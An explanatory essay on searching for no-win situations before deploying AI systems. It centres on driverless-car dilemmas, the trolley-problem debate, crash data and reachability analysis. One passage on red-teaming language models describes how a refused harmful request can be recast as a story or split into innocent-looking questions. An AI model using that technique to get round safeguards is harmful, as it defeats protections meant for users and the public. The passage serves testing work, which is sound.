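# Searching for no-win situations before an AI system is deployed

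## What a no-win situation is and why people look for one in advance

A no-win situation is one in which every action available to a system carries serious risk or breaks an important rule. For example, a driverless car is travelling at 30 mph along a narrow two-way street, with parked vans on its right and a cyclist approaching on its left, when a person steps out from between two vans eight metres ahead. Under hard braking on a dry road (about 8 metres per second squared), the car needs about 11 metres to stop, so if it only brakes, it hits the person at roughly 16 mph. If it steers left, it hits the cyclist, and if it steers right, it hits the vans at a speed that could injure its passengers. Developers can look for such situations before release, using driving simulators for cars and deliberate probing for language models, and decide in advance what the system should do.

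A scenario describes a setting, the agents in it and how they behave, in enough detail to simulate or to give to a model. The street above would be a scenario if it were written out in that much detail. The sample scenario in *Moral Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) includes the map (San Francisco), the type of car (a 2017 Lincoln MKZ) and starting coordinates for the car and two pedestrians. Testers call the car under test the ego vehicle, to distinguish it from the other simulated traffic. For a language model, a scenario can be a page of text, such as a conversation in which a user confides something that is relevant to another person's safety.

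A dilemma is a no-win situation in which at least two options remain and none is better than the others in every respect that matters. *Right vs. Right* (2024), a study of how language models handle hard choices, uses a stricter definition, in which two moral requirements conflict and neither overrides the other. The looser definition suits testers better because they can compare options one respect at a time without first deciding which respect matters most.

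Many unavoidable crashes are not dilemmas. *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes* (Goodall, 2014) describes an automated car stopped at a traffic signal, boxed in by queued vehicles, as a distracted truck driver approaches from behind. A collision will happen whatever the car does. If the car can soften the blow by creeping forward half a metre without touching anyone, it clearly should. If a pedestrian were standing in that half-metre, the same crash would become a dilemma, because softening the blow would mean hitting the pedestrian.

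Some scenes that look hard are not no-win situations. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) includes a car behind a cyclist on a narrow two-lane road, with congestion in the oncoming lane, among its everyday ethical dilemmas. Overtaking is dangerous, but staying behind the cyclist only delays the car. This is not a no-win situation because the car has a good option.

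Goodall's own example of a dilemma puts an automated car on a two-lane bridge when an oncoming bus veers into its lane. The car can leave the bridge, which guarantees a severe crash for it alone. It can hit the bus head-on, a moderate crash for both vehicles. Or it can try to squeeze past on the right, which avoids a crash if the bus corrects its course and causes a severe one if, as is more likely, it does not. A simple way to rank the three is by expected harm:

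$$f(X) = \sum_{x \in X} s(x)\,P(x \mid X)$$

Here X is the set of possible outcomes of one manoeuvre, P(x|X) is the probability of each outcome given that manoeuvre, and s(x) is that outcome's severity score. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the head-on crash scores 5 and that squeezing past fails nine times in ten. If the resulting crash scores 6, squeezing past has an expected harm of 5.4 and the head-on crash is the better choice. If it scores 5.5 instead, the expected harm is 4.95 and squeezing past becomes the better choice, even though the situation on the bridge is the same. Engineers can estimate the probabilities, but somebody has to choose the severity scores, which Goodall regards as the morally difficult part.

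Whether a situation is no-win also depends on when it is assessed. On 23 January 2026, a driverless Waymo car was passing a line of stopped vehicles near a school in Santa Monica, California, when a nine-year-old crossed quickly between two of them. The US accident investigator's preliminary account, the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), records that the car was doing 17 mph, braked and struck the child, who reported minor injuries. Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) puts the speed at contact below 6 mph and estimates, from the company's own model, that a fully attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph. On the published facts this was not a dilemma, because neither account mentions an alternative to braking once the child appeared.

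The road-safety regulator, NHTSA (2026), opened an investigation into whether the car had shown appropriate caution before the collision, given that it was near an elementary school at drop-off time. Stopping distance grows with the square of speed, so by a rough calculation, a car that began the same braking at the same spot at 15 mph would have stopped just short of the point of contact. The speeds are rounded and the margin is thin, but a collision that no driver could avoid in the last second may have been easy to avoid a few seconds earlier. Robotics researchers call a state from which a collision can no longer be avoided an inevitable collision state.

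### Deciding before deployment

At 30 mph a car covers eight metres in 0.6 seconds, which leaves no time to consult anyone. Goodall argues that a car cannot realistically hand control to a backup human driver with less than a few seconds to go, so the computer will probably be driving when a crash happens. Its response will follow from "logic developed and coded months or years ago". In a system that learns from data, training has still fixed the response in advance, though perhaps nobody wrote it down. In *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines*, LaCroix (2022) sharply criticises how engineers use moral dilemmas, but accepts that a vehicle facing unavoidable harm must already have been programmed or trained to decide, however rare the case. LaCroix adds that crashes are scarce in training data, so a learning system may have seen too few to respond well.

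Scale is another reason to look for these situations in advance. A human driver who swerves by reflex affects the outcome of one crash, and a court can judge the reflex afterwards. NHTSA estimated that the driving system in the Santa Monica car ran in 3,067 vehicles, so whatever its designers chose or failed to choose applied to all of them.

Designing a car simply to brake and keep its lane is still a moral decision. Robinson, Smyth and colleagues (2021), in *Ethical considerations and moral implications of autonomous vehicles and unavoidable collisions*, argue that braking alone "is in itself a policy" and has to stand up to scrutiny like any other. They ask whether people would accept it if it meant hitting a child in the road when the car could have swerved into a wall. An exercise in *Developing Competency in AI Ethics* (2026), a set of training materials, describes an empty driverless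 car waiting at a red light. A human-driven car enters the junction on green, a pedestrian starts to cross in front of it, and the driverless car computes that the two will collide. It can pull out and block the way, or stay where it is. If its designers never thought of this case, it stays where it is, and the result for the pedestrian is the same as if they had decided against helping.

Legislation restricts the choice but leaves some cases open. Germany's 2021 act on autonomous driving requires an accident-avoidance system that gives human life the highest priority when some harm is unavoidable, and that does not weigh personal characteristics when lives are at risk either way. According to Comenius Blog's *Top priority*, the European Union's 2022 approval rules contain a similar ban. But Kriebitz, Max and Lütge (2022), in *The German Act on Autonomous Driving*, point out that the act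 never defines a personal characteristic. It does not settle whether a car may hit a jaywalker rather than someone crossing lawfully, and they want a clearer statement on whether the number of people at risk should count. They think the public sector should answer such questions, but until it does, manufacturers still ship software that will act one way or another in each case.

Goodall doubts that adding rules will get far and calls the effort "somewhat futile", because vehicles will keep meeting freak accidents and new road designs. This is a strong argument against writing one rule per scene, but a weaker one against looking for recurring kinds of conflict, provided they can be found without waiting for crashes.

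### Simulation testing and red-teaming

A driving simulator is a program with a map, a model of how vehicles move, and a script or model for every other road user. The driving software under test receives simulated sensor data, or a simplified list of nearby objects, and returns steering and braking commands. The simulator then advances the scene by a short time step, a tenth of a second in *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning*, and the cycle repeats. Testers log quantities such as the time left before two road users would collide if neither changed course or speed. They can move a pedestrian's starting point by a metre and run the test again without putting anyone at risk. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026) simulated 683 scenarios, some from real traffic and some hand-crafted, at an intersection, a merge and a highway.

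Rare events can take a long time to find on real roads. On the 2009 US figures that Goodall cites, vehicles covered about 65 million miles for each involvement in a fatal crash. If an automated car were exactly that safe, its chance of covering M miles without a fatal crash would be e^(−M/65 million), which falls below 1 per cent only at about 300 million miles. The car would therefore have to drive that far without a fatal crash to show, with 99 per cent confidence, that it did better than human drivers. The first global rules for fully automated driving, adopted at a UN forum in June 2026, call for simulation alongside track tests and road trials. *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026) reports that they also require manufacturers to show that their virtual tools are credible. This matters because a simulated pedestrian does only what its model makes it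 do.

Red-teaming is the nearest equivalent for language models. The name comes from military exercises in which one team plays the enemy. Testers, or a second language model they run, write inputs meant to make the system fail or behave badly. They read its replies or score them automatically, then rework the inputs that came closest to succeeding. A red-teamer might ask plainly for dangerous instructions and, if the model refuses, put the same request in a story or split it into ten innocent-looking questions. Developers use the successful attempts to retrain the model or add safeguards.

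Both methods need some adapting before they can find no-win situations. An ordinary tester can stop once the system has failed, but a failure shows only that the action the system took was bad. A car may crash where a better driver would have braked sooner, and a chatbot may give a harmful answer when a harmless one was available. Showing that a situation is no-win takes much more work, because the tester has to show that every action the system could have taken was bad.

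### The procedure and the claim behind it

In outline, the work runs through seven steps, which researchers have tried to very different degrees.

1. Define the target: which actions count as available, which risks as serious, which rules as important. Robotics has an exact definition for unavoidable collisions. Definitions for broken rules, and for language models generally, are looser.
2. Search, by having a program alter scenarios and keep the ones that get worse for the system. Researchers have done this often for ordinary crashes. *Moral Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* altered scenes with a car and pedestrians and checked whether set relations held between the system's outputs before and after the change, which is a hunt for inconsistent behaviour and not quite for scenes that lack a good option.
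3. Check that the situation could really happen, and that nobody has overlooked a safe way out. Models learned from recorded traffic already help with the first of these in crash testing.
4. Choose the few cases that people have time to discuss. For cases found by search, this step is mostly inference from other fields.
5. Ask people for their judgments. The Moral Machine, an online survey from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, collected 39.61 million choices between pairs of crash outcomes, so asking on a large scale is plainly feasible. LaCroix objects to the next move some researchers make, which is to treat the answers as if they were moral facts.
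6. Record the decision in a form engineers can use, such as a ranked driving rule or a passage in a model specification, the developer's written account of how its language model should behave. Germany went from an ethics commission's report to a statute without any search for cases.
7. Estimate what the search missed. Statistics of the kind used for crash-free mileage offer a start, but their extension to no-win situations is again inference.

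No published study appears to take one set of cases through all seven. The existing evidence covers individual parts, and much of it comes from work done for other purposes.

The case for searching rests on a testable claim that cases found by search give people better material for deliberation than handwritten ones. Most of the cases people have judged so far are handwritten, and many descend from the trolley problem, a philosophers' puzzle about diverting a runaway trolley. The red-light exercise is typical, with two options and a collision that the car predicts with certainty. Adding more cases does not remove these limits. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) tested each language model on up to 10,000 distinct scenarios, but all of them were choices between two outcomes, produced by varying nine fixed factors such as age, social status and whether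 the pedestrians were crossing legally. Robinson and colleagues consider the lack of real-world validity a fundamental flaw in much of the experimental work. Cases found by search could include what these leave out, such as uncertain outcomes, a third option, or the few seconds in which the trouble could still have been avoided.

Handwritten cases, though, are short and easy to follow, and a researcher who changes one factor at a time can measure how much that factor sways people. Search also depends on its designers' assumptions, because a program varies only what they have given it to vary. The sample scene in *Moral Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* has one male and one female pedestrian, a contrast typical of handwritten cases. The claim would fail if searched cases, once the impossible ones were removed, posed the same few conflicts that philosophers had already written down. Nobody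 seems to have tested it directly by giving similar groups of people the two kinds of case and comparing how useful each group's judgments were to the engineers who had to build them in.

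## The dispute over whether driving dilemmas deserve attention

Some researchers think nobody should design cars around dilemmas, whether a philosopher wrote them or a program found them. These researchers are mostly thinking of the trolley problem and the surveys based on it.

### From the trolley to the Moral Machine

The philosopher Philippa Foot introduced the trolley problem in 1967. *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles* (Keeling, 2019) discusses two of her cases. In one, a trolley's brakes fail, and its driver can carry on and kill five workmen or steer onto another track and kill one. In the other, a surgeon can kill one patient and use the organs to save five. Most people accept the steering and reject the surgery, although in both cases one person dies and five live. Foot argued that the driver will kill somebody either way and may choose the smaller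 number, whereas the surgeon would be killing one person to help others.

Judith Jarvis Thomson then replaced the driver with a bystander at a switch, who would kill nobody if he did nothing. Foot's explanation implies that the bystander should leave the switch alone, but Thomson thought he was permitted to pull it. Pushing a large man off a footbridge to stop the trolley, however, seemed wrong. Hölzer (2025), in *Enter Technico*, cites a study in which about 90 per cent of people accepted pulling the switch and about 10 per cent accepted pushing the man. Philosophers still disagree about why the cases differ, and Thomson eventually gave up her view that the bystander may pull the switch.

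The Moral Machine adapted the trolley problem to driverless cars. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reproduces a sample screen in which a driverless car's brakes have suddenly failed. If the car stays on course, it kills three elderly people crossing against the signal. If it swerves, it kills the man, woman and boy inside. The visitor clicks on the outcome they prefer.

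A program built these screens from 20 types of character, with one to five characters on each side. Visitors saw 13 screens per session. One was entirely random, and the other twelve tested six contrasts twice each: gender, age, fitness, social status, humans against pets, and larger groups against smaller ones. The program also varied who would die if the car did nothing, whether one group was inside the car, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally. This gave about 26 million possible screens. More than 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories took part, making about 17 choices each.

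The team measured each preference as a gap between two probabilities, averaged over everything else on the screen. For age, the gap was how often people spared the young minus how often they spared the old. It was 0.49, which means that people spared the young about three times in four in a straight choice between the two. The strongest preferences were for humans over animals, for more lives over fewer, and for the young. The preferences for pedestrians over passengers and for staying on course were weak. Nearly half a million people also gave their age, gender, education, income, politics and religion, and none of these reversed a preference.

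Countries differed more. A group that included Japan and Indonesia favoured the young much less than the others did, while a largely Latin American group favoured women and fit people more strongly. The preference for sparing the young also conflicts with rules a German ethics commission proposed in 2017, which forbid any distinction by personal features. Awad and colleagues expected a strong backlash when a car sacrifices a child, though they did not ask regulators to follow public opinion.

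The respondents were volunteers, and the team warned policymakers not to treat the data as decisive. The design also left out much of what makes driving difficult. The car always knew who everyone was and what would happen to them, assumptions that the team called "technologically unrealistic" but needed to keep the project manageable. Respondents had no third option, and when Bigman and Gray (2020) revised the format in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, the apparent preference for treating people unequally largely disappeared. Each choice began after the trouble had started, so respondents could not ask how fast the car had been going or whether it should have slowed down earlier. The situation therefore hardly varied across the 26 million screens, although the victims varied a great deal.

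Awad and colleagues admitted that the frequency of driving dilemmas is "extremely hard to estimate". Drivers who die cannot report that they faced one, and survivors may not have noticed. They argued that the frequency does not matter because people have to agree on an answer beforehand.

### The objection that dilemmas are too contrived

The psychologist Julian De Freitas and colleagues argue in *Doubting Driverless Dilemmas* that driving dilemmas are too contrived to be of practical use and should inform neither engineering nor policy. Anthony and De Freitas (2019) give reasons in *Why the "trolley problem" is the wrong way to think about AVs*. They know of no evidence that human drivers face instant choices between two fatal outcomes with no alternative, and they think programming cars to expect such choices would not make them safer. They add that a car is unlikely to detect anybody's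 profession. They also worry that publicity about cars choosing victims is making people distrust the technology.

The point about professions is a good objection to parts of the Moral Machine, but not to a choice between a pedestrian and a cyclist, whom a car needs to tell apart. Anthony and De Freitas themselves accept that designers may teach cars to prioritize pedestrians over parked cars, which already ranks harms. The lack of evidence from human drivers is also a weaker objection than it seems, since such evidence would be scarce even if dilemmas were fairly common.

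*Why Autonomous Vehicles Are Not Ready Yet* (2023) cites a review by Martinho and colleagues that found no mention of the philosophers' term "trolley problem" in manufacturers' reports. The reports did often mention ethically complex extreme traffic situations, which companies including General Motors and Nvidia called "edge cases".

The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich's argument does not depend on records. As Keeling summarises it, a car slow enough to make a meaningful choice is unlikely to be in a dilemma, and a car fast enough to be in one is unlikely to have enough control to choose. A rough calculation shows where this holds. If a car can brake or turn at a rate a, its stopping distance from speed v is v²/2a, and the distance it covers while moving sideways by w is v√(2w/a). With a at 8 metres per second squared and w at 1.5 metres, these distances are equal at about 22 mph. Below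 that speed, a car that is too close to stop is also too close to steer round the obstacle. At 30 mph, it can steer round but not stop for an obstacle about 8 to 11 metres away. At 60 mph, that range is about 16 to 45 metres. These figures leave out steering delay and the risk of skidding in a sharp swerve, so they overstate the car's control and, if anything, understate Himmelreich's case. But a car at 60 mph takes about a second to cross that range, so a short delay would not eliminate it, and the argument still looks stronger for city streets than for fast roads.

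### Whether a case has to be real to be useful

Keeling calls the core of the objection the Not Going to Happen Argument and sets it out in three steps:

1. Trolley cases are relevant to what morality requires when harm to somebody is unavoidable and the car must choose how to distribute it.
2. Automated cars will not meet such situations.
3. Therefore trolley cases are irrelevant to the design of automated cars.

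The usual reply is to deny the second step with a plausible example, such as Goodall's bus on the bridge. Keeling grants the second step for the sake of argument but says the conclusion still does not follow. The argument also needs the premise that a type of case matters to design only if cars will really meet it, which Keeling thinks is false. The ideal gas law describes a gas whose particles take up no space and lose no energy when they collide. No such gas exists, but the law still describes how pressure, volume and temperature are related in many real gases. Similarly, a trolley case can isolate one feature of an action, such as whether it kills someone or lets them die, that also occurs in real crashes.

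Keeling's example is a motorcyclist skidding towards a crowd on the pavement. An automated car can brake and let the motorcycle kill the pedestrians, or accelerate into the rider, which kills the rider but saves the crowd. If harm were all that mattered, the car would have to hit the rider. Keeling thinks braking is permissible, and concludes that the difference between doing harm and allowing it matters too. The example is meant to refute De Freitas and colleagues, who wrote that avoiding harm is a driver's main safety goal. But they did not say that harm is the only thing that matters morally, so the example refutes a stronger claim than theirs.

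The comparison with gases also has a weakness. Chemists can measure how far a real gas departs from the ideal law, but nobody has a comparable way to check whether a verdict about a simplified case still holds in a realistic one. Königs, in *Of trolleys and self-driving cars*, goes further and doubts that people's reactions to trolley cases track morally relevant differences at all. If that is right, designers can learn little from these reactions about how a car should behave.

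Keeling's defence gives little support for searching for dilemmas in a simulator. If a case can be useful without ever happening, a philosopher can invent it without a simulator. A search for realistic cases is worthwhile only if the second step of the argument is false, or at least doubtful.

Keeling also responds to the philosophers Sven Nyholm and Jilles Smids, who had argued that reasoning about risks is categorically different from reasoning about certain outcomes. Keeling replies that a car dealing with risk still needs a measure of how bad each outcome would be. In the expected-harm formula in the previous section, trolley cases would help people choose the severity scores, and engineers would supply the probabilities separately. Nyholm has since defended the comparison between trolley cases and real crashes in broader terms. *Ethical Accident Algorithms for Autonomous Vehicles and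 the Trolley Problem* (Nyholm, 2023) argues that the comparison is bound to be useful, because even listing the differences helps to show what matters in real crashes.

### Managing risk

In *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management*, Goodall (2016) wants to keep trolley cases as a check on proposed rules. For instance, a car that always maximised overall safety would hit a motorcyclist with a helmet rather than one without, and many people would find that unfair. But Goodall fears that critics can dismiss the whole subject by attacking its least realistic example, and thinks research should start from ordinary risk.

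Suppose a self-driving car estimates a 90 per cent chance that there is a pedestrian on the pavement ahead, a 70 per cent chance that she will run into the road if she is there, and a 98 per cent chance that the lane beside it is clear. Multiplying the first two figures gives a 63 per cent chance of somebody in its path, against a 2 per cent chance of a vehicle in its blind spot. Whether the car should change lanes depends on how bad each collision would be, and it has to change lanes or stay before it is clear whether either will happen.

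Goodall takes a fuller example from a Google patent. A car has stopped behind a large truck that hides the traffic light, and it could move into the left lane for a better view. The patent multiplies a magnitude for each bad event by its probability:

| Bad event if the car moves left | Magnitude | Probability | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| A large truck hits the car | 5,000 | 0.01% | 0.5 |
| An oncoming vehicle hits the car | 20,000 | 0.01% | 2 |
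| A vehicle approaching from behind hits the car | 10,000 | 0.03% | 3 |
| The car hits a pedestrian who runs into the road | 100,000 | 0.001% | 1 |
| The car loses its present camera view | 10 | 10% | 1 |
| The car loses information from another sensor | 2 | 25% | 0.5 |
| The move interferes with a planned right turn | 50 | 100% | 50 |

The four collision risks add up to 6.5, while interfering with the planned turn scores 50, so interfering with the turn counts as much as a 1 in 2,000 chance of hitting a pedestrian. The magnitudes are only illustrations, but they show how a moral judgment can enter a routine manoeuvre in which nobody is likely to get hurt. After a crash, an investigator could at least read such a table and ask who chose the numbers.

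Managing risk has moral problems of its own. Goodall describes another patent in which a car driving between a large truck and a small car moves slightly towards the small car, presumably because hitting it would do less damage. Over millions of miles, drivers of small cars would have slightly more crashes and truck drivers slightly fewer, though nobody had asked either group. Goodall also warns against applying average values to near-certain deaths. The US transport department values preventing one statistical death at $9.4 million, but that does not entitle anybody to pay that sum and kill a person. Goodall suggests that the value assigned to a life should rise steeply as death becomes more likely. If so, Keeling is wrong to assume, in replying to Nyholm and Smids, that severity scores people settle on for certain outcomes will carry over unchanged to risky ones.

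Roff (2018) adds in *The folly of trolleys* that a car makes a series of linked decisions, each with incomplete information, whereas the person at the switch in the trolley problem makes only one. A learning system would have to practise a trolley-like case hundreds or thousands of times. Simulation can supply the repetitions, but somebody would first have to specify which response counted as right.

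### The existing rules of the road

D'Amato, Dancel and colleagues (2022), a group from Ford and Stanford University, think the law already supplies most of the answers to driving dilemmas. In *Exceptional Driving Principles for Autonomous Vehicles*, they treat driving as a social contract made up of the traffic code, court decisions and the duty of care that every road user owes to the others. They put that duty first. In their view, a car may break a specific traffic rule when a collision is imminent, no lawful manoeuvre would avoid it, and obeying the rule would do more harm. But it may not breach its duty to one road user to get out of a conflict with another.

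The second condition comes from the legal defence of necessity, under which a driver admits breaking the law but argues that there was no reasonable alternative. If a cyclist swerves into the automated car's lane, the car may cross a double yellow line when the other lane is empty. If there is oncoming traffic, the car must brake as hard as it can and stay out of that lane, even if swerving would probably do less harm overall. In Stanford HAI's *Designing Ethical Self-Driving Cars* (2023), Chris Gerdes, who co-wrote the paper, says that the car should resolve the conflict with the person who caused the conflict. Drivers who follow the rules can then be confident that an automated car will not sacrifice them to save somebody else.

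This rule is easier to program than a comparison of lives, and it gives a clear answer in many cases where one person has broken the rules, but a less clear one when nobody has. Gerdes accepts that collisions can also follow a mechanical failure, a falling tree or a sinkhole, where no one created the conflict. Two pedestrians might also step out at once. The rule counts any collision as harm, whatever its severity, so it gives little help in choosing between hitting a person and hitting an empty parked van. Case law may not fill these gaps, because D'Amato and colleagues note that few traffic cases reach the appeal courts and that each ruling binds only its own state. Gerdes also accepts that it is fair to ask what a car would do in an unavoidable collision.

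Others propose a still simpler rule, which is to brake in a straight line. *Solving the Single-Vehicle Self-Driving Car Trolley Problem Using Risk Theory* (2019) argues that this is always less risky than swerving, given how tyres grip and how little the car will know. Hölzer, who works on driving ethics for Mercedes-Benz, also wants braking as the default, at least until cars can reliably estimate the risks of swerving. A United Nations regulation on automated lane-keeping also favours braking, allowing evasive steering only if it is at least as safe for everyone involved, causes no collision with another road user in the predicted path, and does not force a vehicle in the target lane to brake unmanageably hard.

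Braking is a sensible default, but it is not always the best action. In Goodall's example, a car is stopped at a signal and a truck is approaching from behind. The brakes are already on, and the useful move is to creep forward. A default also lets testers search specifically for situations in which braking does much worse than some other action.

### How often cars meet these situations

Waymo published new safety figures in September 2026. Its cars had driven 271 million miles without a driver and had 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance, according to *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus* (Loupia, 2026). Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026) gives the company's figure for the reduction as a percentage. Together the two figures imply about 1,026 expected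 injury crashes and about 185 actual ones, or one every 1.5 million miles. A July 2026 study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research body, also found that Waymo's cars crashed less often than human drivers, at 1.28 crashes per million miles compared with 4.06, over roughly 50 million miles, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026).

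These totals do not show how many of the crashes were dilemmas. California's motor vehicle department had received 506 collision reports by August 2022, and Pokorny and Høye (2022) found that studies of such reports consistently described mostly minor collisions, often rear-end ones. Rear-end collisions seldom involve a choice between victims. Hughes (2026) cautions in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint* that crash data for automated cars are much harder to sort through than data for human drivers.

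The 185 crashes show that dilemmas ending in injury came up at most about once in 1.5 million miles on the roads where Waymo operates. The true rate could be far lower, and the count excludes dilemmas that ended in a near miss or minor damage. The limit also doesn't apply to other places. Hölzer similarly warns against assuming that a car able to drive itself in one environment could do so in all of them.

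Even a very low rate of driving dilemmas could matter at scale. Suppose, for illustration, that one injury crash in a hundred was a true dilemma. Waymo's cars would then have met about two in 271 million miles. Americans drive roughly three trillion miles a year, so the same rate would produce about 20,000 dilemmas annually. To find the real rate, investigators would have to reconstruct individual crashes and work out what else the car could have done in the seconds before. Until someone does that on a large scale, the evidence fits the view that driving dilemmas are rare but does not support the claim that they never happen.

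### What a search would have to supply

Anthony and De Freitas's objection is mainly about how a situation arises, so a search has to begin in ordinary traffic, several seconds before the conflict, and show every step that leads to it. Such a search may also answer their claim that studying dilemmas would not make cars safer. If it shows that the car could have avoided the conflict by approaching parked vans at 20 mph instead of 30, engineers can change the speed without a vote on whom the car should hit.

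To address Goodall's and Roff's criticisms, a case should state the car's estimate of the probability that the shape ahead is a person, how likely that person is to keep walking, and how likely each manoeuvre is to injure somebody. These figures have to come from recorded traffic and crash data, because a search program that can set them freely will produce whatever dilemma its designers had in mind. To test the Ford and Stanford principles, the case also has to record who had right of way and who, if anyone, broke a rule. These details may show that the law already resolves many apparent dilemmas. Those it does not resolve, such as the falling tree or the two pedestrians, are better candidates for public discussion.

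Keeling's argument requires none of this, but it does not require a simulator either. A search that returned a failed brake, two groups of victims and two certain outcomes would have used computing time to find a case the Moral Machine could already generate, and De Freitas and colleagues could raise the same objections to it.

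## How to test whether every available action is bad

Before calling a moment in a simulation a no-win situation, a tester has to show that every possible manoeuvre ends badly, including those the car's software would never make. Robotics researchers have worked for more than twenty years on the narrower problem of how to tell whether a collision was avoidable.

### Inevitable collision states

Thierry Fraichard and Hajime Asama introduced the idea of an inevitable collision state, from which every path the car could follow ends in a collision. A state describes the position, heading and speed of the car and everything nearby at one moment. A car heading at 30 mph towards a wall that blocks the whole road five metres ahead is in an inevitable collision state, because it can't stop or steer around the wall in time.

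In traffic, whether every available action is bad depends on what other road users might do. Goodall (2014), in *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles*, notes that a car needs about three seconds to stop from 100 km/h and a loaded lorry about eight, and that nobody can predict surrounding traffic accurately for that long. Goodall gives the example of a driver who approaches a stopped queue at high speed and moves into a turning lane at the last moment. Until then, the manoeuvre looks identical to the start of a rear-end crash. A car programmed to guarantee safety would have to dodge many such drivers every day, which would itself be dangerous. Goodall therefore accepts that road vehicles can make inevitable collision states less likely but cannot wholly avoid them.

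A simulator removes part of this difficulty because the tester knows what everybody else did. Given those movements, the tester can check whether any change in steering or speed would have avoided the crash. But this check relies on hindsight. The car might have escaped by speeding up past a pedestrian who had not yet shown any sign of stepping out, which no sensible driver would have done. The tester therefore needs to record separately whether an escape existed and whether the car had enough information to choose it.

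Zhao, Yurtsever and colleagues (2022), in *Formal Certification Methods for Automated Vehicle Safety Assessment*, point out that Germany's legal rules on unavoidable harm cannot be applied until somebody has determined that the harm is unavoidable. They warn that a car might prepare for impact while it could still escape, or fail to recognise that an impact is certain and lose the time it had to prepare. Testers can make similar mistakes. If they label an avoidable crash unavoidable, they present people with a false dilemma, and if they make the opposite mistake, they may discard a real one.

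### The feasible region and reachability analysis

The states from which some course of action still avoids a collision make up the feasible region. Chen, Lei and colleagues (2024), in *FREA*, define it in a form that a computer can use. They start with a function h(s), which is negative when the car is clear of other vehicles in state s and positive when it has hit one or come too close. Over a whole drive, the highest value of h marks the worst moment. The best result that any driving policy π could achieve from state s is

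$$V^*(s) = \min_{\pi}\,\max_{t}\, h(s_t)$$

If V*(s) is zero or less, at least one way of driving keeps the car clear throughout, and if it is positive, none does. Chen and colleagues call the set of states where V* is zero or less the largest feasible region, because it takes into account every possible way of driving, not just the one installed in the car.

Reachability analysis finds this region by working backwards from collisions. In a simple version, the computer divides all possible states into a grid and marks those in which the car is touching something. It then marks every state from which all available actions lead to a marked state one time step later, and repeats this step until it finds no new states to mark. The marked states are the collisions and the inevitable collision states, and the rest are feasible.

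When a car that can only brake is heading straight for a wall, its state consists of its distance from the wall and its speed. The marked area grows backwards from the wall until its edge matches the stopping distance, v²/2a. If the car can brake at 6.5 metres per second squared, the edge is 7.7 metres from the wall at 10 m/s and 30.8 metres at 20 m/s.

A second vehicle makes the calculation much larger. Even on an empty, flat surface, describing a state takes five numbers: the other vehicle's relative position in two directions, its relative heading, and both vehicles' speeds. With a hundred grid points for each number, there are 10 billion states, and each additional vehicle multiplies that by 100 million, so people who generate crash tests usually rely on approximations.

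Most researchers who identify unavoidable crashes want to remove them from their tests, since a crash that nobody could have prevented is little use for finding faults in driving software. A search for no-win situations would keep those cases. The same approximations can serve both purposes, but an error that hardly matters in crash testing may be serious when people will debate the result.

### Checking for space and stopping distance

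The quickest test uses a few measurements from just before the crash. Ghazal, Gaaloul and Maxim (2026), in *Teach-to-Crash*, apply one to highway collisions that they generate with two language models. They sample the car's position and speed during the last two seconds and label the collision avoidable if, at any sampled moment, the car had at least five metres of free space to the side or more clear road ahead than

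$$d = \frac{v^2}{2a} + 1.5$$

Here a is an assumed maximum braking rate of 6.5 metres per second squared, and 1.5 metres is a safety margin. Ghazal and colleagues chose these values themselves and do not consider the check a substitute for reachability analysis.

A test based only on free space can find an escape route where there is none, or miss one that exists. It counts five metres of free space as an escape route even a tenth of a second before impact, although a car accelerating sideways at 6.5 metres per second squared would need 1.2 seconds to move that far. It doesn't count a three-metre gap, which could be enough to get past an obstacle.

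The two-second window can also make a car fail the braking condition even if it could have seen the object from far away and stopped in plenty of time. A car approaching a stationary object at a constant 60 mph is 54 metres away when the window opens, which is less than the 57 metres the formula requires. At 48 mph, it is 43 metres away and needs only 37, so it passes.

The two experiments used these speeds. With the car set to 60 mph, the check labelled 39.8 per cent of the collisions avoidable, compared with 80.3 per cent at about 48 mph. The lower speed may well have made more crashes avoidable, but the window could also account for part of the difference. The arithmetic above applies only roughly, because the car was colliding with moving vehicles. The comparison is also inexact because each experiment generated its own collisions instead of replaying the same ones at both speeds.

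The same check gave different results for two other generators, with the avoidable share rising from 23.6 to 78.7 per cent for ChatScene and staying at about 31 per cent for PAFOT. When Ghazal and colleagues put different driving software in the car at the higher speed setting, the share for their own generator was 84.1 per cent. The label evidently depends on speed, how the car had been driving, and the kind of crash the generator tends to produce.

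### Learning the feasible region from data

A neural network can estimate V* from examples of driving, without a grid. Chen and colleagues collected 300,000 interactions in a simulator, two thirds of them in ordinary traffic and the rest with vehicles trained to get in the car's way. They set h to −1 when the nearest vehicle was more than 10 centimetres away and to 18 otherwise.

The network cannot be trained on every action in every state, so it learns from the better actions in the data. Training penalises an estimate of V* nine times as heavily for being above the value of a recorded action as for being below it, which pulls the estimate towards the safest actions that any recorded driver took in a similar state. The value of each action depends on how bad the present moment is or on the estimated value of the next state, whichever is worse. Over many rounds of training, a collision at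 the end of a recording raises the values of the states that led to it, much as the marks spread backwards through the grid.

FREA uses the finished estimate to train attacking vehicles. While the test car stays inside the estimated region, an attacker earns a reward for reaching a point on the car's route where the two might conflict. If the car leaves the region or is about to, the training favours attacker moves that bring it back. At intersections in one simulated town, the collision rate was 37.5 per cent with attackers trained without this limit and 5.0 per cent with FREA. In a second town, the rates were 30.0 and 5.7 per cent.

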